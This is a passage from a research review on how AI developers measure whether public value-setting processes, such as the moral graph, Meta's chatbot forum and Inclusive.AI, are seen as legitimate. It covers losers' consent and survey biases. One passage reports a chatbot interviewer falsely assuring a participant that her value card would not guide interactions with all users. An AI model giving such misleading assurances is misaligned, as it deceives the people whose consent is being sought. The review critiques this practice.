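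Participants might reasonably have had opinions about how the study weights criteria. In the fuller version of the guides, each criterion has a weight proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only the person who wrote it rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 5, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This rule gives individuals a good deal of influence, and some participants would probably call it generous to minorities while others would call it unfair.

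By contrast, Hitzig and colleagues warn that a shorter version of the guides often reflects the dominant views among participants. It keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt, all compatible with one another. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short guide includes neither request. These participants would be the obvious people to ask about losers' consent, but ranking replies and rating criteria gave them no opportunity to comment on what the researchers left out.

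### What participants said about the process

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the process itself. Their 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account, and condensed the interview into a "values card", a list of what to pay attention to in such a situation.

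Next, participants read three AI-written stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers linked two values when most people agreed that one was wiser than the other in a given context. This produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes.

The follow-up questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as agreement. One item was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. These percentages combine mild and strong agreement, so a process that everyone rated 4 would score the same as one that everyone rated 5.

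The best-known result, that 89% found the moral graph fair, comes from a question about only a small part of the graph. Participants saw their own value beside two neighbouring ones, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and said whether their value had ended up in a fair position. They were judging 3 cards out of 85. The paper's abstract reports this as 89% who thought the final graph was fair. An appendix describes the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That would be an impressive level of losers' consent, but the fullest account of the question supports only the claim that 89% thought their own value's position was fair.

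A transcript in the paper also raises doubts about what participants thought they were approving. A Christian woman who opposed abortion received a card telling ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow what she considered false religions. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She refused again, then agreed "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the transcript shows no change to the card.

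The assurance was misleading, because the researchers intended the graph as a target for training models that serve everyone. Her card went into the graph's branch on religion, where a different value ranked highest. If she later said that she felt well represented, her answer would have been based on a false idea of how the researchers would use her card. This is one conversation out of 500, and the paper doesn't report her answers to the follow-up questions. Still, it's a good reason to test participants' understanding before relying on their approval.

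Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge two omissions. They did not ask whether an appropriate group of people had taken part, which is the first legitimacy question on Edelman's list. They also collected opinions only on the graph. They had not yet finished training a model on it, so participants could not judge the model's behavior.

The organisers of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots asked participants how valuable they found it. Over a weekend in October, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, recruited by the polling firm YouGov, took part in a deliberative poll on 38 proposals. The subjects included whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of the small-group discussions,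 the briefing materials, the plenary sessions with experts and the event as a whole.

According to the report's summary, participants in every country rated the event at 8 or above. The detailed results report scores above 8 in all four countries only for the small-group discussions. Brazilians were the most positive and gave most parts of the event 8 or more. Evaluators citing the forum should use the small-group figure.

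Calling the event valuable is also very different from calling it fair or legitimate. A participant may value a weekend of good conversation but expect Meta to ignore the outcome, or may find the sessions dull but the procedure fair. The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered the opinion surveys without attending. Their answers help to show whether the discussions changed people's minds about the proposals, but they had no event to rate, so the 8 out of 10 figure has no comparison.

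The forum measured understanding better. Chang and colleagues asked five factual questions before and after the event. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. Among Brazilian participants it rose only from 25.3% to 32.7%, and the share who could identify how chatbots work fell slightly. All five questions were about AI, so none tested whether participants knew what Meta would do with their answers, knowledge that matters more when they rate the process.

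A third set of ratings comes from Inclusive.AI, a platform on which people chat with an AI about a contested topic, discuss it with each other in a forum and then vote. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tested the platform with 183 people who had visual impairments or came from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, groups that AI developers often overlook. Participants considered an image that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They then voted on what the generator should do about stereotypes when a prompt leaves details open. They could keep the current model, have it use more information about the user, have it track the user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

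Participants rated three statements about the process from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The experience was enjoyable or meaningful | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| The developers will use my contributions appropriately (paraphrased) | 6.14 | 1.03 |
| I would trust this process to decide on bias in line with public consensus (paraphrased) | 5.80 | 1.06 |

Of the three statements, the one about trust is closest to perceived legitimacy and has the lowest score, although 5.80 out of 7 is still high. The first statement combines two things. The second is a prediction, and some participants doubted it. One wrote, "I am skeptical though that developers will do the right thing", and mentioned time limits and the work involved in meeting disabled people's needs. The participants also used AI far more than most people did at the time, with 52% using an assistant such as ChatGPT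 almost every day. Their ratings are therefore informative only about keen users in these groups.

### Comparing one procedure with another

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two rounds of statement voting on Polis, each with 300 Americans. One round repeated Anthropic's exercise with the same request, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and began with 25 comments taken from the moral graph interviews. The moral graph process scored higher than Polis on every relevant question.

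This does not prove that the moral graph is the better method. The researchers describe the three groups as equivalent representative samples, but do not say they assigned people to procedures at random. Groups that match on age, sex and politics can still differ in how easily they are pleased or how they feel about AI. The topics also differed, and moral graph participants could choose among three scenarios, while those in the Polis rounds had no choice of topic.

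The experience of taking part was also very different. In the moral graph process, a chatbot asked each participant personal questions and wrote up the answers, whereas Polis participants mostly voted on strangers' statements. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, an AI interview made people feel more heard, so part of the moral graph's advantage may come from the interview rather than from how the researchers combined the values. A fairer test would interview everyone and randomly assign them to procedures that differ only in how the answers are used. The 89% figure has no comparison group, because only the moral graph participants answered the question about their value's position.

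The Inclusive.AI experiment did use random assignment. It varied two things, the voting rule and the distribution of voting tokens, which gave four groups of 44 to 47 people. Under the first rule, participants spread their tokens over the options in a weighted ranking. The alternative was *quadratic voting*, in which the number of votes a person casts for an option is the square root of the tokens they spend on it:

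$$\text{votes} = \sqrt{\text{tokens}}$$

A person with 100 tokens could cast 10 votes for one option, or spend 25 tokens on each of four options and cast 5 votes for each. Each extra vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last, so people have a reason to concentrate their tokens only where they care a great deal. Supporters of quadratic voting argue that this lets a minority with strong feelings prevail over a nearly indifferent majority.

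Participants held either equal numbers of tokens or an unequal split in which 20% of them held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. With the unequal split, each favoured participant has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. If each token counts as one vote, the favoured fifth controls 80% of the vote. Quadratic voting counts the square root of the tokens spent on an option, which reduces the advantage from 16 times to 4 times. If everyone spends all their tokens on a single option, the favoured fifth casts half of the votes.

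Sharma and colleagues report that participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic combination. On a five-point scale, participants rated quadratic voting about 0.39 points higher than ranking on fairness, but about 0.22 points lower on participatory democracy and 0.20 points lower on civil liberties. Equal tokens had a clearer benefit, raising the score for electoral democracy by 0.28 points.

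These categories come from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that assesses national governments, and some of them are a poor fit for a vote on an image generator. For example, one scale covers judicial constraints on the executive, and one question was whether the process was "better than any other form of government". The researchers also compared 23 separate scores. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 23 would look significant by chance for each factor they tested, so the smaller effects deserve little weight.

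A second experiment did not clearly confirm the winner. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used nearly the same four combinations with 114 US residents, all users of generative AI, who voted on how a model should interpret a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The average ratings of the voting process, out of 5, were:

| | Equal tokens | 20% of people hold 80% of tokens |
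|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 3.89 | 4.17 |
| Weighted voting | 3.96 | 3.93 |

This time quadratic voting came last with equal tokens and first with very unequal tokens. With only 26 to 30 people per group, this order may be due to chance. If the standard deviation of ratings was about 0.8, as it was for a similar item in the first experiment, the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.21. The gap of 0.28 between the highest and lowest averages is well within what chance could produce.

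In the second experiment, equal tokens had a large effect on one score, raising participants' rating of political equality by about 0.8 points. This is plausible but nearly true by definition, since people who receive the same number of tokens have equal voting power. Sharma and colleagues also report that combining quadratic voting with equal tokens made participants less worried about unexpected outcomes. Together, the two experiments give a developer reason to hand out votes equally, but they don't settle which voting rule people consider more legitimate.

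Neither the 13 questions about voting in the first experiment nor the four averages from the second measure losers' consent. A participant whose preferred option lost could call the voting rule fair and still refuse to accept a model that followed the result. The first experiment was a good opportunity to ask about this, because the researchers knew how each person had divided their tokens and could have analyzed the losers' answers separately.

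### Who answered which question

| Project | Respondents | What they judged | Main result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | 1,002 US adults who had discussed and read about generative AI | Individual rules for a chatbot | Chosen rules scored at least 0.723, equivalent to 85% support in both opinion groups | Whether participants thought the process fair or accepted the finished list |
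| Meta's chatbot forum (2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How valuable the event and its parts were | Small-group discussions scored above 8 out of 10 in every country | Whether participants thought the process fair |
| Inclusive.AI, first experiment | 183 people with visual impairments or from the Global South | The process and one of four voting procedures | Trust in the process averaged 5.80 out of 7; quadratic voting with equal tokens rated most democratic | Whether those who lost the vote accepted the result |
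| Inclusive.AI, second experiment (2024) | 114 US users of generative AI | One of four voting procedures | Averages from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5 | Which voting rule people prefer, because the groups were small |
| Moral graph (2024) | 500 US adults | Whether their own value had a fair position among its neighbours | 89% agreed | Whether the right people took part, and whether participants would approve of a trained model |
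| OpenAI's ranking survey (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four replies to each prompt | About 80% agreement with an AI model's reading of the Model Spec | What participants thought of the Model Spec or the survey |
| OpenAI's follow-up on criteria (2026) | 982 people, including 685 from the 2025 survey | Three replies to each prompt, two of them new | The higher-scoring reply won a little over 60% of comparisons | Whether participants thought the choice and weighting of criteria fair |

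## Checking whether high ratings come from the process

Most of the ratings that AI projects have published are high. Participants in the first Inclusive.AI experiment gave the experience 6.23 out of 7, and 89% of those in the moral graph trial thought their value had a fair position. A well-run process could earn such scores. But people also give high ratings for reasons that have little to do with how the organiser ran the process, and an evaluator can test for most of them:

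| Rival explanation | Sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing by habit | The same people agree that the process was fair and that it was unfair | Word half of the items in reverse |
| Pleasing the organiser | Ratings are lower when an outside body collects them | Randomly assign who asks the questions |
| Justifying effort | People who did more work rate the process higher, though they gained nothing by it | Randomly vary the work and keep everything else the same |
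| Dissatisfied people leaving | Those who left had given lower ratings at earlier stages | Ask a short question at every stage |
| Scores bunched at the top | Many people choose the highest answer | Add questions that are harder to agree with |
| No comparison | The organiser reports a single score | Randomly assign some people to the ordinary procedure |
| Liking the outcome | Winners rate the process higher than losers do | Randomise both the process and the outcome |

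Most of these tests use random assignment because the signs alone are ambiguous. If the people who worked hardest gave the highest ratings, the work may have raised their opinion of the process, or they may have worked hard because they already liked it.

### Habit, politeness and effort

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Suppose 100 participants see "The process was fair" and, a few pages later, "The process was unfair". If 85 agree with the first and 25 with the second, at least 10 people agreed with both, and the 85% overstates how many thought the process fair. Researchers usually correct for this by flipping the scores on the reversed statement before averaging. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to both statements then gets a 4 and a 2, which average to a neutral 3.

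Fulay and colleagues used both kinds of wording when they tested a display of other participants' views. People who saw the display agreed more that they trusted the legitimacy of the votes, by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and agreed less that they would be hesitant to rely on the process for other issues, by about 0.9 points. Habitual agreement would have raised both scores. It is also unlikely to explain differences between randomly formed groups, since each group should contain about as many people who agree habitually. It is mainly a problem for absolute figures such as "85% agree".

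Reversed items can also cause problems. In the same experiment, an AI interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about 2 points but made no difference to a reversed item on whether the proposals failed to reflect the participant's opinions and experiences. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the wording confused people. But the two items also differ in subject, so someone can feel that an interviewer listened and still think the proposals don't reflect their views. A reversed item should keep the original's subject and change only the direction of the statement.

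Participants may also give high ratings to please whoever is paying them. Fulay and colleagues recruited only people with an approval rating above 95% on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Workers who want to keep their approval rating high have some reason to be agreeable. Still, in follow-up interviews with the lead researchers, one participant called the process "some bull" and another suspected that it was rigged.

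To measure politeness, a company could send half of its participants a survey under its own name and have an independent research firm survey the other half anonymously. If 85% of the first group and 72% of the second call the process fair, about 13 points of the company's score are due to who asked. The true figure may be larger, since participants could guess that the company pays the research firm. Where criticising an organiser is dangerous, the gap could reflect fear as well as politeness. It also helps to pay people before they answer and to tell them that their answers can't affect their pay.

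People who have spent hours on a task may persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. The closest evidence from AI concerns a related effect, in which people overrate something because they helped to make it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped to build AI agents that would answer questions about home energy on their behalf. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description and tested the agent. The participant and the agent then separately answered questions on the same five scenarios.

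Most participants came to think that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. When people and their agents answered separately, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract. Fell concludes that participation and transparency can work as an "overtrust engine". With 12 people and no control group, the study can't show that involvement caused the high opinions, let alone that effort did. People might have been just as impressed by an agent that someone else had built for them.

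This check is easy to copy. An evaluator could ask participants who say that a set of principles reflects their views to choose between chatbot replies in new situations, then count how often the principles favour the replies they chose. An organiser could isolate the effect of effort by giving a random half of participants a tedious extra form that does not affect the result. If that half rates the process higher, effort is inflating the score. A lower rating would be harder to interpret, because annoyance at the form could hide the effect.

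Fulay and colleagues' results offer little support for effort justification. Participants who took the AI interview spent 45 minutes more than the others, but among participants who never saw the display, the interview raised trust by only 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

### Who is left, and what a high score is worth

A rating can rise during a process without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 people start, and 140 of them (70%) call the process fair halfway through. Then 50 people leave, of whom only 15 had called it fair. If the remaining 150 keep their opinions, 125 of them (83%) will call it fair in the final survey. Researchers can use the halfway answers to see that the increase came entirely from departures. People who refuse the invitation never answer the halfway question, so researchers need a different method to account for them.

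Dropout can also distort a comparison between groups. Fulay and colleagues interviewed some participants and invited them back a week later to vote on proposals, but recruited the others separately just for the vote. Anyone who found the AI interviewer irritating could decline to return, whereas the new recruits had no earlier stage after which to drop out. Some of the interview's apparent benefit could therefore come from losing participants who disliked it.

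Scores bunched at the top of the scale also leave little room for a better process to score higher. An average of 6.23 out of 7 can rise by at most 0.77. If two processes both score around 6.5, one may be much better than the other without the ratings showing it. Items that are harder to agree with spread the scores out. For example, many participants who agree that "The process was fair" would hesitate to agree with "I would let this process decide the rule I care about most".

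High average ratings are also easy to get. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums, on divorce law, the voting age and the constitution's article on women's life within the home. The researchers told respondents that several thousand citizens were taking part and, after each vote, whether the majority had agreed with them. In fact, nobody counted the votes. The researchers assigned each respondent's wins and losses at random and explained this at the end of the study.

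Respondents rated the statement "The process was fair" from 1 to 7 before they learned that the referendum was made up. Those who had won all three votes gave an average of 5.82, and even those who had lost all three gave 5.09. These ratings were reasonable, since respondents were judging the referendum as the researchers had described it. But if even the losers of a made-up vote rate it above 5, a rating of 5.5 for an AI company's process is unremarkable. The company would need to show that similar people rate its ordinary procedure lower.

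### Liking the outcome

Outcome favourability is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because wanting a result can change a person's opinion of the procedure that led to it. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers read about an algorithm that would decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. They read how the developers had built it and how often it made mistakes about different demographic groups. The researchers then told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them, choosing the result at random.

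Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer. Passing had a larger effect on ratings than whether the algorithm was biased against particular groups. The effect was weaker among people with more education. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who judges an algorithm's fairness by its users' feedback has to allow for this effect. It may be smaller in a value-setting process, because people who help to write a chatbot's rules rarely have a personal stake in the result, as these workers did.

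In the Irish mock referendums the effect was large, although the stakes were imaginary. After the first vote, Kern and colleagues asked people how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Losers scored 1.79 points lower than winners on a seven-point scale. Fairness ratings, which the researchers collected after all three votes, varied less:

| Number of votes lost | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) |
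|---|---|
| 0 | 5.82 |
| 1 | 5.62 |
| 2 | 5.31 |
| 3 | 5.09 |

Losing all three votes therefore lowered fairness ratings by 0.73 points, while losing a single vote lowered acceptance ratings by 1.79 points. The two questions are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that people can think a vote was fair and still be reluctant to accept its result. An organiser who asks only about fairness will miss much of the losers' discontent.

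People who lost all three votes also became slightly less trusting of political institutions than those who lost none, by 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 40. Losing one or two votes made no significant difference. A value-setting process can involve dozens of votes, so some participants may lose on nearly everything they care about. The results should report these participants' trust in the company separately.

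*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) found a similar pattern in two survey experiments with the general population. People considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference.

Outcome favourability can raise or lower the same procedure's fairness rating depending on which questions the organiser chooses. Suppose 90% of winners and 60% of losers would call the procedure fair. If the organiser adopts only rules that 85% of participants support, the overall score is 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 60 = 85.5%. If the organiser takes on disputed questions and the typical majority is 55%, the score is 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 60 = 76.5%. Avoiding disputed questions therefore raises the score by 9 points without making the procedure any fairer.

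At a minimum, organisers should report winners' and losers' ratings separately. A gap between them doesn't prove that the outcome caused it. The losers may have distrusted the company from the start, or moderators may have deleted more of their statements. Kern and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by assigning wins and losses at random, but an AI company can't honestly invent results for a process it intends to act on.

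The company could instead randomise which true result each person hears first. After voting on about 40 statements, almost everyone will have won some votes and lost others. The company could tell a random half of participants about a vote they won and the rest about a vote they lost, ask everyone how fair the process was, and then reveal the remaining results. The difference in average ratings between the two groups would estimate how much hearing about a win rather than a loss affects the fairness rating, and no one would have been misled.

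### Randomising the process and the outcome

Randomising the outcome measures how much people's ratings depend on winning. To find out whether the procedure also matters, researchers randomise both, which gives four groups: winners and losers under one procedure, and winners and losers under another. The standard analysis fits an equation such as

$$\text{fairness} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (P \times W)$$

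where *P* is 1 for people who get the new procedure and 0 for the ordinary one, and *W* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. β₀ is the average rating from losers under the ordinary procedure. β₁ is the effect of the new procedure on losers, and β₂ is the effect of winning under the ordinary procedure. The last coefficient, β₃, is called the *interaction*. It is the amount by which the new procedure's effect on winners differs from its effect on losers. If β₃ is negative, the new procedure does more for losers than for winners, as an organiser seeking losers' consent would hope.

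Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome*, analysed 12 experiments of this type with more than 5,000 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In the three experiments they ran themselves, Dutch adults watched a short cartoon about a decision in their municipality, such as whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees. In the cartoon, either the municipal government decided, or 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the question for a day and the municipality carried out the majority's preference. Respondents had already stated their own preference, so the researchers knew who had got the decision they wanted.

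The other nine experiments were Swedish. In one, people read that either politicians or citizens voting in a referendum had decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Two were field experiments in which school classes received about $290 on average and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome* gives the results on a fairness scale from 0 to 1. These estimates leave out the interaction, so each is an average effect over the other condition:

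| Respondents | Number | Effect of a participatory procedure | Effect of a favourable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults: refugee centre | 796 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Dutch adults: hiring police or social workers | 760 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Dutch adults: cutting police or social workers | 915 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Swedes at a train station | 456 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Swedish school staff | 222 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
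| Swedish high school students | 399 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Swedish university students | 139 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Swedish school pupils | 272 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Swedish high school students | 99 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Swedish high school students (real money) | 603 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Swedish high school students (real money) | 214 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Random sample of Swedish adults | 1,001 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The participatory procedure scored higher every time, though among the school staff the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The simple average of the 12 effects is 0.17, or about one point on a seven-point scale. A favourable decision usually had a somewhat larger effect, averaging 0.21.

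In the two Dutch experiments on police and social workers, the procedure mattered far more than winning when the municipality had money to hire one or the other, but neither mattered much when it had to cut one or the other. Perhaps people care less about losing when both options are good. That would be encouraging for AI projects, since many disputes about a chatbot's behaviour are between two acceptable replies. But the two experiments also worded their fairness questions differently, which may account for part of the difference in results.

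The interaction was close to zero in most of the experiments, so losers and winners gained about equally from the participatory procedure. (The appendix has the same column of interactions for both field experiments, apparently by mistake, which leaves 11 usable estimates.) The one clear exception was the random sample of Swedish adults, where β₁ was 0.20, β₂ was 0.33 and β₃ was −0.14, so the procedure raised losers' ratings by 0.20 and winners' by only 0.06.

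In that experiment, winners rated fairness 0.19 higher than losers did under the participatory procedure, and 0.33 higher under the ordinary one. Werner and Marien argue that researchers should compare participatory processes with the representative decision-making that people have now. On that comparison the losers were clearly better off, although a critic who thinks losers should be as satisfied as winners would call the 0.19 gap a failure. For an AI company, the equivalent is to compare losers in a public process with people who dislike a rule that the company's own staff wrote.

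Esaiasson and colleagues, who collected the data for the nine Swedish experiments, think that governments can gain little by adjusting procedures. They disagree with Werner and Marien less than it seems, because Werner and Marien report ratings of fairness, while Esaiasson and colleagues are concerned with acceptance of the decision. Only part of an increase in fairness carries over to acceptance. If a procedure raises fairness ratings by 0.17, and each increase of 0.1 in fairness raises acceptance by 0.05, then acceptance goes up by only 0.085. Winning has an advantage over any procedure because it raises acceptance directly as well as through fairness.

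All of this evidence comes from public policy in two European democracies. Except in the field experiments, people judged a procedure they had only read about or watched. Respondents may also have been comparing a citizens' forum or referendum with politicians they disliked. If so, ratings could differ for a process that sets AI values, because an AI company's staff may be more or less popular than a town council.

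### An experiment in which everyone lost

In the most relevant AI experiment on losers' consent, by Fulay and colleagues, every decision went against the participant. The 181 American crowd-workers voted on three proposals about work: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants.

The experiment had a 2×2 design that varied whether participants had the AI interview and whether they saw a display of other people's positions and experiences. Participants explored the display after voting and before learning the result. It showed each interviewee as a cartoon figure on a line from low to high support, positioned by a language model's prediction from their interview. Those who saw the display had to open the profiles of an opponent, a supporter and someone in between, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences.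 Of the 181 people, 42 had both the interview and the display, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display and 47 had neither.

The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decisions came about by 0.77, both large effects. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. Fulay and colleagues report a 90% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64. The more usual 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.70, which includes zero.

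Participants' views on the policies did not measurably change, which rules out the explanation that trust rose because the display persuaded the losing side to support the result. They still disagreed with the decisions but thought better of the process.

The figure of 0.71 needs a qualification, because the analysis includes an interaction between the display and the interview. It is the display's effect on people who did not take the interview. The interaction for trust was −0.53, so among people who did take it, the display raised trust by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Taking the group with neither as zero, the estimated levels of trust were:

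| | No display | Display | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Interview | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The interview made people feel more heard, but by these estimates, people who had both the interview and the display trusted the process less than those who had only the display. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so were more disappointed when they lost. Another possible reason, based on their follow-up interviews, is that some interviewees worried that nobody had looked at their profile, which people without a profile had no reason to worry about.

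Both explanations are uncertain. The interviewees and the other participants joined at different times and by different routes, so the interview was not randomised as cleanly as a true 2×2 experiment requires. The researchers also estimated the interaction for 18 outcomes, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. This evidence does not justify abandoning interviews, but a company should not assume that more participation always increases trust.

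Three further limits affect how far the results apply to AI values. First, the proposals concerned work policy, and people may care less about a chatbot's rules. Second, there were no winners, so we don't know whether the display narrowed the gap between winners and losers or would have pleased both equally. Third, the comparison group was a weak baseline, because people with neither the interview nor the display voted, learned that they had lost and received almost no explanation. One of them told the researchers that a percentage would have made the result more believable. Showing the vote count might therefore achieve much of what the display did, and a future experiment should include a group that sees only the count.

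### Trust without a fairer process

In this experiment, each participant was shown whichever outcome they had opposed, so the announced result did not come from a count of votes. To make the result believable, Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles to show so that average support matched it. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd with average predicted support of 41%, while opponents saw one with 63%. The profiles came from real interviews, but this selection meant that the display did not give a neutral picture of the participants.

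The display nonetheless made people trust the legitimacy of the votes more. A few participants were suspicious. One correctly speculated that the percentages "were not real", but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The convincing display helped to remove their suspicion about the vote. A company could use the same method to win trust for rules it had already chosen.

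Fulay and colleagues would probably reply that they selected the profiles because an experiment on losers needs every participant to lose, and that they don't recommend the practice. An honest system would display everyone's actual views. They could add that displaying these views improves the procedure itself, because people can judge a decision better when they can examine the experiences and opinions behind it. Participants they interviewed asked for this kind of openness, along with credible oversight and ways to challenge a result.

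This is a good defence of the display in an honest process. It doesn't help an evaluator who has only the ratings, because participants couldn't reliably tell an honest display from an arranged one. The evaluator would have to check the display against the organiser's records.

Fairness ratings can also rise with even less justification. *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, the appendix to a survey experiment, reports that among 1,394 people who disliked a decision, those who saw a "good loser" message rated it 0.27 to 0.30 points fairer, depending on the version. Whether the winning majority was slight or large made no detectable difference, although a large majority is arguably a better reason to accept defeat. *Chapter 7 Main effects* reports increases of 0.25 and 0.35 points among winners and losers together in a Norwegian experiment from the same project. These effects are small, but a few sentences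 produced them without changing the decision or the procedure.

An evaluator can test directly whether ratings respond to the quality of a process. In a pilot study, the evaluator could randomly assign participants to a sound procedure or to one with a serious fault, such as a company quietly discarding the most popular rule, each with or without an attractive display. If the faulty procedure scores just as well, participants can't detect the fault. If it scores lower only when there is no display, the display is hiding the fault. The pilot would require some temporary deception, so the organiser should explain the fault to participants afterwards and keep the results out of the real process.

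## Estimating the ratings of people who would not take part

Suppose a company has ruled out the rival explanations, and 84% of its participants sincerely think the process was fair. To claim that the public would agree, it has to estimate how everyone else would have rated the process if they had taken part. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, raise the same problem for decisions. They define a mini-public's output as representative if it matches what the population would have decided after a similar process. Nobody can observe how people who did not take part would have rated the process or what they would have decided, so every estimate depends on assumptions about them.

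### Who ends up taking part

Many AI projects recruit from an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who have signed up with a polling or research company to answer surveys. Citizens' assemblies usually select by lot, drawing names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, explains that if everyone drawn takes part, the sample will on average match the population even on traits nobody measured. An opt-in sample is certain to match only on the features the organiser controls, for example by setting quotas for age and gender.

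In practice most people decline, which removes much of the advantage of selection by lot. Spada and Peixoto looked at 343 mini-publics with a recorded acceptance rate and found that the median was 4% and that 90% had rates below 11%. These rates are not fully comparable, because organisers count acceptance differently. The UK's 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool for selection, so its rate was 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted as accepting.

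Low acceptance biases the ratings only if people's reasons for declining are related to their opinions. *Explaining non-participation* (Jacquet, 2017) reports interviews with 34 people who had turned down invitations to Belgian mini-publics. Some had a scheduling conflict or were absorbed in their private lives, which tells us little about how they would have rated the process. Others felt unqualified, disliked public meetings, were alienated from politics or expected the mini-public to have no impact. The last two groups could plausibly have given low ratings for legitimacy.

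More recent research on assemblies also finds that participants are unusual. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no quotas, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and more formal education. Bechtold and Gangl (2024) conclude that self-selection often undermines organisers' efforts at balance. The closest parallel to an AI company's process may be Austria's Good Council, which an activist set up privately, without a democratic mandate, to give away €25 million of her inheritance. In *Participation in the Good Council*, Haselmayer (2025) studied who wanted to take part and why, using two surveys conducted before the council began. An AI company could run similar surveys before its own process at little cost.

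### Reweighting by group

The usual correction is to average the participants' ratings within each group, then combine the averages using each group's share of the population:

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_{g} \pi_g \, \bar{y}_g$$

Here π_g is the population share of group *g* and ȳ_g is the average rating from participants in that group. In this invented example, chatbot users are overrepresented:

| | Share of participants | Share of population | Call the process fair |
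|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Non-users | 20% | 50% | 60% |

The raw score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. Weighting by the population shares gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. Equal shares are realistic for the United States, where 49% of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, according to a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026).

The population shares have to be up to date. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) reports a rise from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. An evaluator who used the 2023 figure in the example would get 65%.

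Reweighting gives the right answer under two conditions. First, taking part must be unrelated to the rating within each group, so that the non-users who came gave the same average rating as those who stayed away would have given. Second, every group must be represented. If no non-users had come, there would be none of their ratings to reweight.

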